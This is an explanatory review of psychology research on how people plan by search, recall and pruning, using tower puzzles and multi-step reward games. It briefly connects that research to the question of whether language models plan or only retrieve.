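# How people plan from memory, shortcuts and limited search, and what this implies about language models

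## What does it mean to plan by search, and what does it mean to plan by recall?

Planning is choosing a sequence of actions before acting, by considering where the sequence would lead. People plan the order of a morning's errands, the courses to take over a degree, or the next few moves in a game of chess. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have studied planning since the 1950s, and they often describe it in one of two ways. In planning by search, a person generates possible sequences of actions, compares their results and picks one. In planning by recall, a person remembers a sequence that worked before and carries it out, perhaps with changes. People do both, often within a single task.

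### Why nobody can try every plan

A state is a situation a problem can be in. The state space is the set of all these situations, linked by the actions that turn one into another. For a driver crossing a town, the states are the junctions and the actions are driving along the streets between them. Search means finding a way through the state space from the current state to the goal.

Exhaustive search is the most thorough kind of search. It examines every possible sequence of choices, so it cannot miss the best one, but the number of sequences grows quickly with the number of steps. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* that a planner who faces K options at each of N steps has Kᴺ sequences to evaluate. With five options and ten steps, that is 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625 sequences. Checking one per second without stopping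 would take 113 days, and an eleventh step would increase that to about a year and a half.

So people who search must search selectively, and for that they need heuristics, which are quick rules or estimates that usually point to good options but don't guarantee the best one. For example, a driver who follows the rule "take the street that heads towards the station" can ignore nearly all the possible routes. The rule fails when a river lies in the way and the only bridge is behind the driver.

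Planning by recall doesn't require comparing options. A commuter who has driven to the station a hundred times takes a remembered route without comparing it with others, however many there are. Recall succeeds only if a suitable route is already in memory and still works today.

Whether the commuter is planning depends on the definition. Kuperwajs and colleagues define planning as mentally simulating the consequences of possible courses of action and selecting the one with the highest expected value. Somebody who simply repeats yesterday's route does not do this. The looser definition at the start of this section includes a commuter who remembers the route, considers whether it will lead to the station today and then takes it, but not one who turns the wheel without thinking about where the road goes.

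### The Tower of Hanoi

Psychologists have long used the Tower of Hanoi puzzle to study how people plan. The puzzle has three pegs, one of which holds a stack of disks with the largest at the bottom. The player has to transfer the whole stack to another peg, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one (Freiberger, 2012, *The Tower of Hanoi*).

Three numbers describe any position in the three-disk Tower of Hanoi. They give the pegs that hold the smallest, middle and largest disks, in that order, with the pegs numbered from left to right. For example, (1,3,1) means that the smallest and largest disks are on peg 1 and the middle disk is on peg 3. The order of the disks on each peg doesn't need recording because a larger disk can never sit on a smaller one. Each disk can be on any of three pegs, so three disks have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 positions, and n disks have 3ⁿ.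 A diagram with a dot for each position and a line between any two positions that are one move apart shows the complete state space.

The largest disk can move only when all the smaller disks are together on one peg and the third peg is empty. This determines the length of the shortest solution, because it forces every solution to do three things in order.

- Move the n − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg.
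- Move the largest disk to the goal peg.
- Move the n − 1 smaller disks from the spare peg onto the largest.

The first and last of these are the same puzzle with one disk fewer, so the player can apply the rule repeatedly until only one disk remains to move. A rule that applies to smaller versions of its own problem is recursive. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves for n disks, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1. For one to five disks, this gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 moves, and the general formula is 2ⁿ − 1.

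| Disks | Positions (3ⁿ) | Shortest solution (2ⁿ − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 7 |
| 4 | 81 | 15 |
| 5 | 243 | 31 |
| 8 (the original puzzle) | 6,561 | 255 |

Freiberger notes that once a player knows the method for the Tower of Hanoi, extra disks make the solution longer but not much harder to find. The mathematician Andreas Hinz, whom she interviewed, says that the puzzle becomes "pretty hard" when it starts and ends with the disks scattered over the pegs. With n disks, such a puzzle can always be solved in at most 2ⁿ − 1 moves, but the player can no longer apply the method in its simple form.

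### Three ways to make the same seven moves

Here is the shortest way to move three disks from peg 1 to peg 3. The last column concerns the recursive rule, explained below.

| Move | Disk | From peg | To peg | Position afterwards | New goals the rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (small) | 1 | 3 | (3,1,1) | 3 |
| 2 | 2 (medium) | 1 | 2 | (3,2,1) | 0 |
| 3 | 1 (small) | 3 | 2 | (2,2,1) | 1 |
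| 4 | 3 (large) | 1 | 3 | (2,2,3) | 0 |
| 5 | 1 (small) | 2 | 1 | (1,2,3) | 2 |
| 6 | 2 (medium) | 2 | 3 | (1,3,3) | 0 |
| 7 | 1 (small) | 1 | 3 | (3,3,3) | 1 |

A player who knows only the rules of the puzzle can plan by searching. From (1,1,1) there are two legal moves, leading to (2,1,1) and (3,1,1). The player writes down both positions, then every new position one move further on, and continues, skipping any position already on the list. The successive steps add 2, 2, 4, 2, 4, 4 and 8 new positions. With the starting position that makes 27, which is every possible position in the puzzle. The goal is among the last eight, and tracing the path back from it gives the seven-move solution. A player who forgot which positions had already come up would face as many as 2 × 3⁶ = 1,458 sequences of seven moves.

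A player who knows the recursive rule starts from the large disk. It has to go to peg 3, so the medium disk must go to peg 2, so the small disk must go to peg 3. These three goals, each needed to achieve the one before, produce move 1. Once the large disk has moved, the player needs two more goals, which are to move the medium disk to peg 3 and therefore the small disk to peg 1. This player compares no alternatives but has to keep unfinished goals in mind.

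Someone who has memorized the list "small to 3, medium to 2, small to 2, large to 3, small to 1, medium to 3, small to 3" can recite it with closed eyes, without thinking about goals or positions.

All three players would look the same on film. McAllister (1985), in *Problem Solving and Beginning Programming*, recounts that in the 1970s the psychologist Herbert Simon distinguished four or five strategies that all solve the puzzle in the fewest possible moves. Some depend on understanding the puzzle's structure, and others on noticing regularities in the order of moves or on remembering an earlier success. In the table, for example, the small disk moves every other turn, cycling from peg 1 to 3 to 2, and between its moves the other disks have only one legal move. A player can solve the puzzle by following that pattern without knowing why it works.

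### Telling the methods apart

Adding a fourth disk, with peg 3 still the goal, can show which method a player is using. A player who recites the three-disk solution starts by moving the small disk to peg 3, and after seven moves has stacked the three smaller disks there, where the largest disk needs to go. A player who moves the small disk in the same cycle as before makes fifteen legal moves but ends with the whole tower on peg 2, because the direction of the cycle reverses when the number of disks is even. A player who uses the recursive rule solves the puzzle, moving the small disk to peg 2 first. A player who searches also solves it, but may have to list up to 81 positions.

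Here the errors are more informative than the successes. A tower wrongly built on peg 2 shows quite precisely which pattern the player remembered, but a correct solution could come from the rule, a long search or a second memorised list. A test of this kind therefore works only if the player has not seen the new puzzle before.

Timing also provides evidence. If a player uses the recursive rule, the pauses should fall where the rule requires new goals, with the longest before move 1 and the next longest before move 5. Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, reports that the time people take over a move correlates strongly with the number of subgoals they must set before it. This is good evidence against recitation at an even pace, but weaker evidence against memorising the moves in blocks. Someone who did that might also pause before move 5, because a natural place to divide the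 list is around the large disk's move.

Researchers usually combine several measures for this reason. Fansher, Shah and Hélie (2022), in *The effect of mode of presentation on Tower of Hanoi problem solving*, gave 138 students a four-disk puzzle and then a five-disk one to solve, either on a screen or in their heads. They treated few moves and long pauses between moves as signs of a complex strategy, checked whether the first puzzle helped with the second, and afterwards asked the students what they had done. The pauses alone would be ambiguous, because students who worked in their heads had to remember where every disk was and speak each move aloud, which takes time whatever the strategy.

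This difficulty applies to research on planning in general. Kuperwajs and colleagues call planning inherently unobservable, and say that the main method for studying it is to fit a computational model to people's choices and see how closely the model predicts them. If two models predict the same choices, this method can't distinguish them until somebody finds a task where their predictions differ.

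### Newell and Simon: problem solving as heuristic search

Most of this vocabulary goes back to Simon and the computer scientist Allen Newell. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) wanted a theory that would both predict how well a person would do and explain which processes the person used. The mature version of their theory came in Newell and Simon's 1972 book *Human Problem Solving*.

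In Newell and Simon's account, as Anderson summarises it, a solver starts in an initial state and has a set of operators, actions that change one state into another. Together these define a problem space, and solving the problem means finding a sequence of operators that leads through it to the goal. People generate paths as they go, by making or imagining moves, and Newell and Simon did not suppose that anyone holds the whole space in mind. VanLehn (1988), in *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition*, adds that a player may be unable to estimate how many states a puzzle has even after solving it several times.

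The problem space also depends on what the solver takes to be relevant. VanLehn gave a nine-year-old girl a puzzle about three men of different weights crossing a river in a small boat. She seemed to track only which bank each man and the boat were on, and to ignore the current, the possibility of swimming, and everything else about a real river.

A heuristic guides the search. People often use hill climbing, which means choosing whichever move makes the current state look more like the goal. Move 3 on the three-disk tower conflicts with this heuristic, because the small disk has to leave the goal peg and the player seems to move further from the goal. Anderson reports that people are very reluctant to make such moves.

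Means-ends analysis works better. The solver finds the biggest difference between the present state and the goal and picks an operator that would remove it. If something blocks that operator, clearing the obstacle becomes a new subgoal. On the tower, this produces the chain of goals that the recursive rule requires. Anderson quotes a participant who reasoned this way aloud. Disk 4 had to reach peg 3, but disk 3 was in the way and had to go to peg 2. Disk 1 was in the way of that move, so disk 1 should move first. Newell and Simon thought that everyday reasoning had the same form. Their example was a father who wants to take his son to nursery school but finds that the car won't start. He needs a battery, so he needs a repair shop, and so he needs a telephone.

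Anderson objects that this account, which is built on fixed procedures, copes badly with the fact that the same person solves the same problem differently on different days. Its best evidence also comes from puzzles whose instructions contain everything the solver needs, so solvers have little use for memory. Memory became central when researchers turned in the late 1970s to subjects such as physics, chess and medical diagnosis. They expected expertise to let people, in VanLehn's words, "substitute recognition for search". An expert would identify the type of problem and retrieve a template for its solution, while a novice would search haphazardly.

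According to Anderson, Newell thought that routine and difficult problems differ in how much search they involve, not in the kind of thinking, and that people move from one to the other as soon as something unfamiliar comes up. For example, a player who knows the recursive rule retrieves it from memory, just as the reciter retrieves seven moves, but the rule is more general and leaves more to work out each time.

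### Stopping at a good enough option

A searcher can use a heuristic to decide where to look, but also needs to know when to stop. Economists had assumed that people know all their options and choose the best one. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon wrote that there was no evidence that people perform the calculations this requires when a choice is at all complex. He proposed that they divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory and look for an action that leads to a satisfactory one. He called this satisficing.

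Simon gave the example of someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next, so the seller can't compare all the offers and choose the best. The seller accepts the first offer of at least $15,000. This threshold, which psychologists call the aspiration level, can change. In a draft of the paper, Simon (1953) suggested that it rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

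A chess player can save a great deal of search by looking ahead for positions that are clearly won, tentatively picking a move that could lead to one, and then checking the opponent's other replies. If a reply spoils the plan, the player drops the move and tries another. Simon estimated that sixteen moves, eight by each side, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, or some thirty options per move. When he tried this procedure on two positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each. This was a rough trial by one man, and Simon admitted that he had drawn his proposals from "casual empiricism" and that people need not use them all the time. The trial does show that search and memory work together, because a player who could not recognise a won position on sight would not know when to stop searching.

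### The question about language models

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, and it will write a plan if asked. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati argues that it does so by approximate retrieval, rebuilding likely text from its training data without working out the answer, and that it therefore does not really plan. Seven correct moves on a famous puzzle cannot settle whether he is right about the process, because a person or a machine could have either recalled them or worked them out. Even if he is right about the process, his conclusion may not follow. If people also plan largely from memory, then relying on memory does not by itself show that a language model does not plan. Experiments can measure how much people plan from memory and how well they plan when memory doesn't help.

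## How well do people solve tower puzzles as the puzzles get harder?

How well people do on tower puzzles depends a good deal on whether the experimenter requires the fewest possible moves or accepts any legal route to the goal. When the fewest moves are required, university students fail about four in ten of the longer problems with four disks. When any legal route counts, healthy adults solve nearly every problem on a related puzzle, the Tower of London. Most experiments with the Tower of Hanoi use three to five disks, and results for six or more are scarce, so there is little basis for saying how people would do on the eight-disk original.

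### Sixty problems with four disks

Welsh and Huizinga (2005), in *Tower of Hanoi disk-transfer task*, gave 87 university students 60 problems each. The experimenter set out four disks, showed the student a card with the target position, and told the student the minimum number of moves needed to reach it. The minimum ranged from 6 to 15, with six problems at each length. Students had one attempt at each problem and no time limit, and they earned a point only if they reached the target in the minimum number of moves.

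The analysis covers 81 students. It excludes three who had suffered head injuries and three who had scored very badly and seemed not to understand the task. Half the students worked through the problems from shortest to longest, and half worked through them in random order.

| Order of problems | Solved, 6 to 10 moves (of 30) | Solved, 11 to 15 moves (of 30) | Total (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | 25.0 (83%) | 19.3 (64%) | 44.3 |
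| Random | 24.8 (83%) | 17.3 (58%) | 42.1 |

The target position mattered too. The target was a tower in half the problems and spread-out disks in the other half. Students did about equally well on both when the solution was short, but clearly worse on the spread-out targets when the solution was long. This fits Hinz's remark about scattered disks.

A 15-move problem contains the shorter ones, because the recursive rule builds a large tower out of smaller ones. Welsh and Huizinga therefore expected students who began with the short problems to notice the structure and do better. Those students averaged about two points higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Students who got the problems in random order improved during the session, but the only significant gain came between the second and third quarters, when the average problem length also fell from 11.2 moves to 10.3.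 Some of that gain may reflect easier problems.

After the last problem, each student explained how to move a whole four-disk tower. About 80% said that the largest disk should go to its goal first, and about 80% said that the smaller disks have to get out of its way. Fewer said that the player then repeats the process (62%) or that the smaller disks should form their own tower on the spare peg (45%). Only 32% gave all four parts. Whether a student mentioned the tower on the spare peg was the best predictor of their score, accounting for about 17% of the variation.

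Students who could explain more of the strategy averaged 45.6 problems, against 39.9 for the rest. They were already ahead in the first 15 problems, so they either discovered the strategy quickly or had some other advantage from the start. Interviews held after the test can't show which. Being able to explain the strategy also differs from being able to use it. Welsh and Huizinga describe another experiment from Welsh's laboratory in which students who had learned a form of the recursive strategy did better than an untaught group, but solved no more problems than students who had only played with the puzzle beforehand, even though the players could explain less of the strategy.

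### From trial and error to the recursive strategy

Few people start with the recursive rule. *Tower-noticing triggers strategy-change in the Tower of Hanoi* (Ruiz and Newell, 1989) examined recordings of three people who talked aloud while solving the five-disk puzzle several times. All three began with trial and error guided by two rules: never move the same disk twice in a row, and never put a disk back on the peg it has just left.

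If players follow these rules strictly, they have a choice only on the first move, because after that the small disk cycles round the pegs. The result therefore depends on where the small disk goes first. Ruiz and Newell think that players avoid putting it on the goal peg because they don't want to block that peg. With five disks this is a mistake, because on the eighth move the second-largest disk lands on the goal peg, where the largest disk needs to go. All three people realised their mistake when they put that disk there, or soon afterwards.

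Two of them later switched to the recursive strategy. AS, a participant in an experiment Anzai and Simon published in 1979, gave up halfway through her first attempt. She later tried the puzzle with one disk, then two, then three, and began to reason recursively at three. RN switched during his first attempt, with four disks stacked on the spare peg and the largest on the goal peg. In both cases the change happened within a single move. The remaining player, PD, solved the five-disk puzzle five times without finding the strategy.

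According to Ruiz and Newell, the difference was that AS and RN began to see a stack of small disks as a tower they could move as a unit. All three people found a two-disk tower trivial. Someone who treats the top two disks of a three-disk tower as one object has turned it into a two-disk tower, and can do the same again with four and five disks. Before this switch, AS and RN set themselves eleven goals in total. They planned and carried out all five that involved two-disk towers, but dropped all six that involved larger towers and went back to trial and error.

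Ruiz and Newell also reproduced the switch in a computer model written in Soar, a program that implements Newell's general theory of thinking. For each person, they gave the model the ability to notice towers at the point where that person had started noticing them. The model can therefore explain how noticing a tower leads to the recursive strategy, but not why some people notice towers and others don't.

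Three people are also too few to show how common the switch is, and talking aloud may have encouraged it. In *The Roles of Media, Language, and Practice*, Worth, Mercieri and colleagues gave a four-disk puzzle to 95 undergraduates and asked half of them to explain their reasoning as they worked. Among students who had not practised on smaller towers, those who explained their reasoning needed fewer moves than those who worked silently.

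### The cost of remembering a goal

A player who uses the recursive strategy has to set goals aside and return to them later. People remember these goals less reliably than the stack that psychologists and programmers long used to picture them, which loses nothing and always returns the most recent goal first. Anderson and Douglass (2001), as summarised in Hodgetts and Jones's *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption* (2006), timed people on 15-move Tower of Hanoi problems. Setting a goal aside took hardly any measurable time, but players moved more slowly when they had to recall a goal, especially one they had set long before. They were also more likely to forget older goals.

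Anderson and Douglass concluded that goals fade with disuse, as other memories do. Altmann and Trafton (2002) also treated goals as ordinary memories, and tested their model against times and errors on the Tower of Hanoi. They added that a player who links a goal to a visible cue before setting the goal aside should recover it more easily on seeing the cue again. Anderson and Douglass thought that people rarely make this effort.

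Hodgetts and Jones tested the disagreement by interrupting people as they solved six-move problems on a screen. On some trials, a short questionnaire about mood appeared after the third move. Participants resumed faster if they had a brief chance to prepare before the questionnaire, and more slowly if the visual cues had changed when they came back. Both results favour Altmann and Trafton. In *Interruption of the tower of London task*, an earlier study using the same kind of problem, people took longer to resume after longer or more complex interruptions.

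These findings help to explain where people go wrong on the Tower of Hanoi. Welsh and Huizinga note that errors and long pauses are most frequent just after a large disk has reached its goal. The player must then recall the overall aim and set new goals. Because both happen at the same point, the pause doesn't show how much time each takes.

### The same puzzle in disguise

The number of positions in a puzzle is a poor guide to how hard people find it. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon (1985) compared the three-disk tower with puzzles that had a different story but the same 27 positions and the same moves between them. People took up to 16 times as long on the hardest version as on the easiest, which was the ordinary tower. Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991) describe these results in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* and propose a model to explain them.

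Two of the disguised puzzles involve three monsters of different sizes and three globes of different sizes. In the Move version, the monsters pass the globes around until each holds the globe that matches its own size. The monsters play the part of the pegs and the globes that of the disks. The rules correspond to those of the tower, except that large globes behave like small disks:

- Only one globe may move at a time.
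- If a monster holds two globes, only the larger may move.
- A globe may not go to a monster that holds a larger one.

In the Change version, each monster keeps one globe and changes the globe's size. The monsters now correspond to the disks, and the three possible globe sizes correspond to the pegs. On average, people took about twice as long to solve the Change version as the Move version.

Since the positions and the connections between them are identical, a computer searching the state space would do the same work on every version. But people have to keep more in mind in some versions than in others to check that a move is legal. On the ordinary tower, the player can see whether a disk is on top and whether it would land on a smaller one. In the Move version, the player may have to compare globes that two different monsters are holding. In the Change version, the player has to imagine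 the globe at its new size and then compare it with another. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon briefly showed people single moves and asked whether they were legal. People took longer to answer when they had more things to picture.

The extra time per move was too small to account for the very large differences in total time. Kotovsky and Kushmerick explain the rest by dividing people's solutions into two phases. In a long exploratory phase, people moved slowly, often broke the rules, and ended up no nearer the goal than when they started. Then, in the last minute or so, they went almost straight to the solution, at much the same speed on every version. On the monster puzzles, which take at least five moves, people made 13 to 18 legal moves and 8 to 14 illegal ones.

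Kotovsky and Kushmerick argue that during the exploratory phase, remembering the rules takes up so much capacity that people can't plan even two moves ahead. Once people know the rules well, that capacity becomes free for planning. The timing of the last five moves supports this. People paused before the first and third of these moves and made the others quickly, as if they were planning in pairs, with one move to clear an obstacle and one to use the cleared space. Before the final phase, they made such pairs no more often than chance would predict.

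Their computer model has a working memory, which holds what a person has in mind, that overloads at about five items. Its moves correlated 0.73 on average with those of human players, compared with 0.44 for a program that moved at random. The model is less independent of the data than these figures suggest, because its makers gave it a 0.6 chance of mastering a rule after breaking it in the Move version and only 0.3 in the Change version, which builds in part of the difference in difficulty. Anderson has proposed another explanation for the two phases, that people weigh the drawbacks of hill climbing against those of means-ends analysis.

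Independent support comes from experiments that use the objects to reduce how much players must remember. Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, had 24 students move oranges between plates under rules like those of the tower. Each student had to recite the rules twice without a mistake before starting, yet students still made errors, and made more with three rules than with one. Another 24 students used objects that physically enforced most of the rules, and they made no errors. In one version, the objects were full cups of coffee, which would spill if a small cup stood on a larger one, and a cup could not be moved while another was on top of it. *Thinking With a Mouse* similarly found that people solved the Change version in half the time when they could manipulate the pieces directly instead of using paper and pencil.

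People also carry skill from one version of the puzzle to another. In *Why Are Some Problems Easy?*, Gunzelmann and Blessing (2000) gave 37 people twelve problems on each of three versions, in varying order. The monster puzzle was the hardest, a version about stripping paint came next, and the ordinary tower was the easiest. People solved the disguised versions faster if they had already worked on another version. Experience with the disguised versions did not speed up the ordinary tower, probably because people were already solving it about as fast as they could. Only two of the 37 could accurately describe what the versions had in common, so Gunzelmann and Blessing think people had learned general procedures without noticing the analogy.

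### The Tower of London

The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice introduced the Tower of London in 1982 to test planning in patients with frontal lobe damage. It has three balls of different colours and three pegs, which hold one, two and three balls. The player moves one ball at a time to match a target arrangement. The balls are all the same size, so any ball can go on any peg that has room. The puzzle has 36 positions, and no two are more than eight moves apart. Unlike the Tower of Hanoi, it has no single recursive method that solves every problem.

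These small numbers make it possible to compare people with search programs in detail. In *Performance of Humans vs. Exploration Algorithms on the Tower of London Test*, Fimbel, Lauzon and Rainville (2009) compared how quickly the time people and programs take grows as the shortest solution gets longer. They did not compare absolute speeds, since a computer is vastly faster. They calculated this growth for a program that remembers every position it has examined and for one that remembers only the path it is currently following.

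| Moves in shortest solution | Steps, remembering every position | Steps, remembering only the current path |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 10 |
| 3 | 32 | 31 |
| 4 | 44 | 98 |
| 5 | 56 | 311 |
| 6 | 69 | 989 |
| 7 | 81 | 3,146 |
| 8 | 90 | 10,010 |

The program with little memory keeps reaching the same positions by different routes and examining them again. Each position allows three moves on average, so every extra move in the solution roughly triples the work. The program with plenty of memory never re-examines a position, and its work grows by about the same amount with each extra move. Fimbel and colleagues also ran a random version of the low-memory search 2,048 times on each problem to estimate its difficulty, because two problems of the same length can differ in how many routes lead away from the start and how many reach the target.

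In the first test, 35 healthy people with an average age of 72 attempted 15 problems of one to five moves. Solution times rose faster than a straight line, and an exponential curve, which multiplies by the same factor at each step, fitted them best. The estimates for particular problems correlated 0.92 with people's average times, compared with 0.86 for the program that remembered everything. People took longer on some three-move problems than on some four-move ones, so difficulty did not depend only on the number of moves.

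Thirty young adults then solved 35 problems, five at each length from two to eight moves. Their times also rose with length up to five moves, and an exponential curve again fitted best. The evidence that they searched like a program with little memory is weaker. The correlations were 0.92 for the estimates from the low-memory search and 0.90 for the program that remembered everything. This difference was not statistically significant, although the paper's discussion treats it as if it were. A gentle exponential curve and a straight line are hard to tell apart over so few lengths.

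The young adults' times hardly changed from five to eight moves. The low-memory program needs about 32 times as much work for eight moves as for five, but none of the calculations for search programs correlated significantly with people's times on these problems. Fimbel and colleagues counted 597 of the 600 attempts at this level as valid, meaning the person reached the target without breaking a rule, so the participants had not given up.

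Faster hand movements explain only a little of this. Before and after the test, participants made 20 free moves as quickly as they could, and their average time fell by about 20%, from 24.8 to 19.8 seconds, whereas an eight-move problem needs 60% more movements than a five-move one. Fimbel and colleagues also argue that if people had only become quicker at the same method, their times would have fallen over each set of five problems of equal length, which did not happen. They think people learned useful sequences during the test, such as a four-move sequence that swaps two balls on the same peg, or one that moves a stack from one peg to another. A person who knows these sequences can treat each as a single step and so has far fewer combinations to consider. This explanation is based on informal observation and what students said in earlier projects, but the experiment did not record which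 sequences people used.

The order of the problems is a more serious limitation. Every participant worked from the shortest to the longest, so anyone facing an eight-move problem had already solved 30 others. Because practice and difficulty increased together, the results can't separate their effects. The flat stretch therefore doesn't mean that an eight-move problem is as easy as a five-move one for somebody new to the puzzle. To test that, an experimenter would have to give the problems in random order, as Welsh and Huizinga did with half their students, or start different people at different lengths.

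Some people may also have stopped looking for the shortest route once the problems became hard. Participants were told to use the fewest moves, but the times include any legal solution, however long. Free moves took about a second each by the end of the test, so a few extra ones would have added little to the total time.

### How much people plan before they move

Fimbel and colleagues measured how long the young adults took to make their first move after seeing the problem, and how long they then took to finish. Both times rose with the number of moves needed, up to five. Beyond that, preparation time kept rising while the time spent moving fell slightly. Fimbel and colleagues suggest that people chose a few subgoals in advance and then used familiar sequences of moves to reach them, but call this evidence indirect.

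Other researchers have tried to measure how far ahead people plan. Ward and Allport (1997) used a version of the Tower of London with five disks of equal size, which allows longer and more varied problems. They found that people can plan further ahead when told to, but are limited by how many subgoals they have to hold in mind. According to Hodgetts and Jones, Phillips and colleagues (2001) found that people can efficiently plan up to two subgoals before they start, and then check and revise the plan as they go. Each subgoal may take several moves, so two subgoals can cover all of a short problem but only the start of a long one. A long pause before the first move therefore shows some planning, but people who pause only briefly may still plan after they start. Even on the five-move monster puzzles, people who had mastered the rules stopped to think again before the third move.

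## How many steps ahead do people look, and which options do they ignore?

People probably look only a few steps ahead when a problem is large, but the number depends on how researchers estimate it. The most detailed estimate, from a board game, is four to six moves, counting both players' moves. People also ignore many options within that range. They often stop considering a line of moves once it includes a large loss, even if a larger gain comes right after it, and they drop moves that look poor at first glance.

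### How choices reveal depth

Pauses on a tower puzzle show when people are thinking, but not how far ahead they are looking. Their choices can show this when looking further ahead would lead to a different move. Suppose a move earns £1 now but forces a loss of £5 two moves later. A player who looks only one step ahead will take it, unlike one who looks three steps ahead. A single choice is weak evidence, because a far-sighted player may be careless or a short-sighted one lucky, but the pattern becomes clearer over hundreds of choices.

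Researchers estimate how far ahead a person plans by fitting a model to that person's choices. The model has a few adjustable settings, called parameters, which may include how far it looks ahead and how often it moves at random. Researchers adjust these until the model's choices match the person's as closely as possible, then take the model's search depth as the person's planning depth. This works only if the person plans in roughly the same way as the model.

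Measured planning depth also depends on the task. In the two-step task, which Kuperwajs and colleagues describe as perhaps the most influential in this field, people make just two choices in a row, so the task can't measure a depth greater than two, even in people who can look further ahead.

### Stopping at a large loss

Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, taught 46 volunteers to move between six boxes on a screen. From each box, two keys led to two other boxes. The volunteers practised until they could reach a named box in a set number of moves on nine tries out of ten. After that, every move earned or cost money. Most moves earned or cost 20 pence, one earned 140 pence, and three brought a large loss, which was 70 pence for 15 volunteers, 100 pence for 16 and 140 pence for 15.

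In each round, the computer put the player in a random box and set the number of moves, from two to eight. The player tried to earn as much as possible over the whole round. With two options per move, an eight-move round has 2⁸ = 256 possible sequences. In half the rounds, players had to enter their last two to four moves all at once, without seeing the result of each. Everyone played 48 rounds, and Huys and colleagues analysed the last 24.

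A player in box 3 has three moves to make. Going through boxes 6 and 1 to box 2 brings the large loss, then a loss of 20 pence, then a gain of 140 pence. Going through boxes 4 and 2 and back to box 3 avoids the large loss and loses 20 pence in total. If the large loss is 70 pence, the first route gains 50 pence and is clearly better. If the large loss is 140 pence, both routes lose 20 pence.

A player can save effort by ignoring whatever follows a large loss, which is a form of pruning. Huys and colleagues represented this in their model as a probability of stopping:

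value of a move = money from that move + (1 − p) × value of the best continuation

Here p is the probability that the player stops looking ahead at that point. The model uses one value of p for moves that bring a large loss and another for all other moves. The table shows how many pence the route through the large loss would seem to be worth to a player who stops only after large losses. The other route is worth −20 pence.

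| Probability of stopping after a large loss | Large loss of 70 | Large loss of 100 | Large loss of 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +50 | +20 | −20 |
| 0.5 | −10 | −40 | −80 |
| 0.75 | −40 | −70 | −110 |

A player who stops half the time would still accept a loss of 70 pence, but not one of 100 or 140. In the experiment, people starting from box 3 willingly took the route through the large loss when it was 70 pence and reliably avoided it when it was 140. So the same tendency to stop can lead to different choices when the amounts differ.

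Depth also mattered. When players started from box 1 with five moves, they could reach box 3 with three moves left and face the same choice again. This time they tended to avoid the large loss, even when it was 70 pence and accepting it would have earned them more.

### How well the pruning model fits

Huys and colleagues compared several models. A model that searched every sequence to the end matched 77% of people's choices, compared with half for guessing. Adding a single probability of stopping at any step improved the fit. Adding a separate probability of stopping at large losses improved it again, even after a penalty for the extra parameter. A model that only learned which moves had led to good outcomes did much worse than the models that looked ahead.

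The best model also included a pull towards boxes that had usually led to rewards. From box 6, a player could pay 20 pence to move to box 1 and then collect the 140 pence on the next move. With at least two moves left, people did this 90% of the time. With only one move left, they could not collect the 140 pence and would have earned 20 pence by moving to box 3, but they still chose box 1 about 40% of the time. With this pull, the model matched 91% of choices. Huys and colleagues had used the same choices to set the model's parameters, so this figure doesn't show how well it would predict new ones.

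Pruning cost nothing in the group with losses of 140 pence, because there was always an equally good route without a large loss. It cost money in the other two groups, but 26 of the 31 people in them still had a higher estimated probability of stopping after a large loss than after other moves, compared with 14 of the 15 people in the 140 pence group. These probabilities are estimates from the model, not counts of how often people stopped.

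The stopping probabilities did not differ reliably between groups, and people lost more money where pruning was more costly. Huys and colleagues conclude that pruning is a reflex, and compare it to the way pigeons keep pecking a light that signals food even when pecking it prevents them from getting the food. But players could learn that pruning was costly only by looking past a large loss, or by trying such a route and remembering the result, and 48 rounds may have been too few for that. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest adjustment in how much people pruned.

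### Pruning compared with loss aversion

Loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, could produce the same choices as pruning. For example, suppose a loss of 100 pence is followed by a gain of 140. Someone who prunes sees only the loss and values the sequence at −100. Someone who considers both amounts but feels the loss as if it were 240 also values the sequence at −100.

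To separate pruning from loss aversion, Huys and colleagues fitted a separate weight for each of the four amounts. People weighed the large loss about 1.4 times as heavily as the large gain. Pruning still improved the model's fit, but adding loss aversion to the best pruning model did not. So loss aversion alone can't explain the choices.

The evidence on loss aversion is mixed. In *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*, Faulkner, Huys and colleagues (2022) used the same game with a large loss of 140 pence. The model with separate weights and pruning again fitted best, but the large gain counted about three times as much as the large loss. Faulkner and colleagues acknowledge that the game makes it hard to separate pruning from a taste for risk. The evidence that people prune is therefore stronger than the evidence about how they weigh losses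 and gains.

The 2022 experiment by Faulkner and colleagues mainly tested a theory by Dayan and Huys, which predicted that people who are currently depressed would prune less than others and so spend more time considering unpleasant outcomes. The 2012 experiment had found more pruning among healthy volunteers who reported more mild symptoms of depression. Faulkner and colleagues compared 30 depressed people who were not taking medication with 31 healthy people. Both groups pruned, and a statistical test gave moderate support to there being no difference between them. The healthy participants had an estimated probability of about 0.6 of stopping after a large loss. Pruning also did not vary with the severity of symptoms, but the depressed participants had mild or intermediate depression, so the result may not extend to severe cases.

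Faulkner and colleagues also found that when eight moves remained, a model that searched every sequence predicted people's next move no better than chance. The pruning model predicted choices about equally well however many moves remained.

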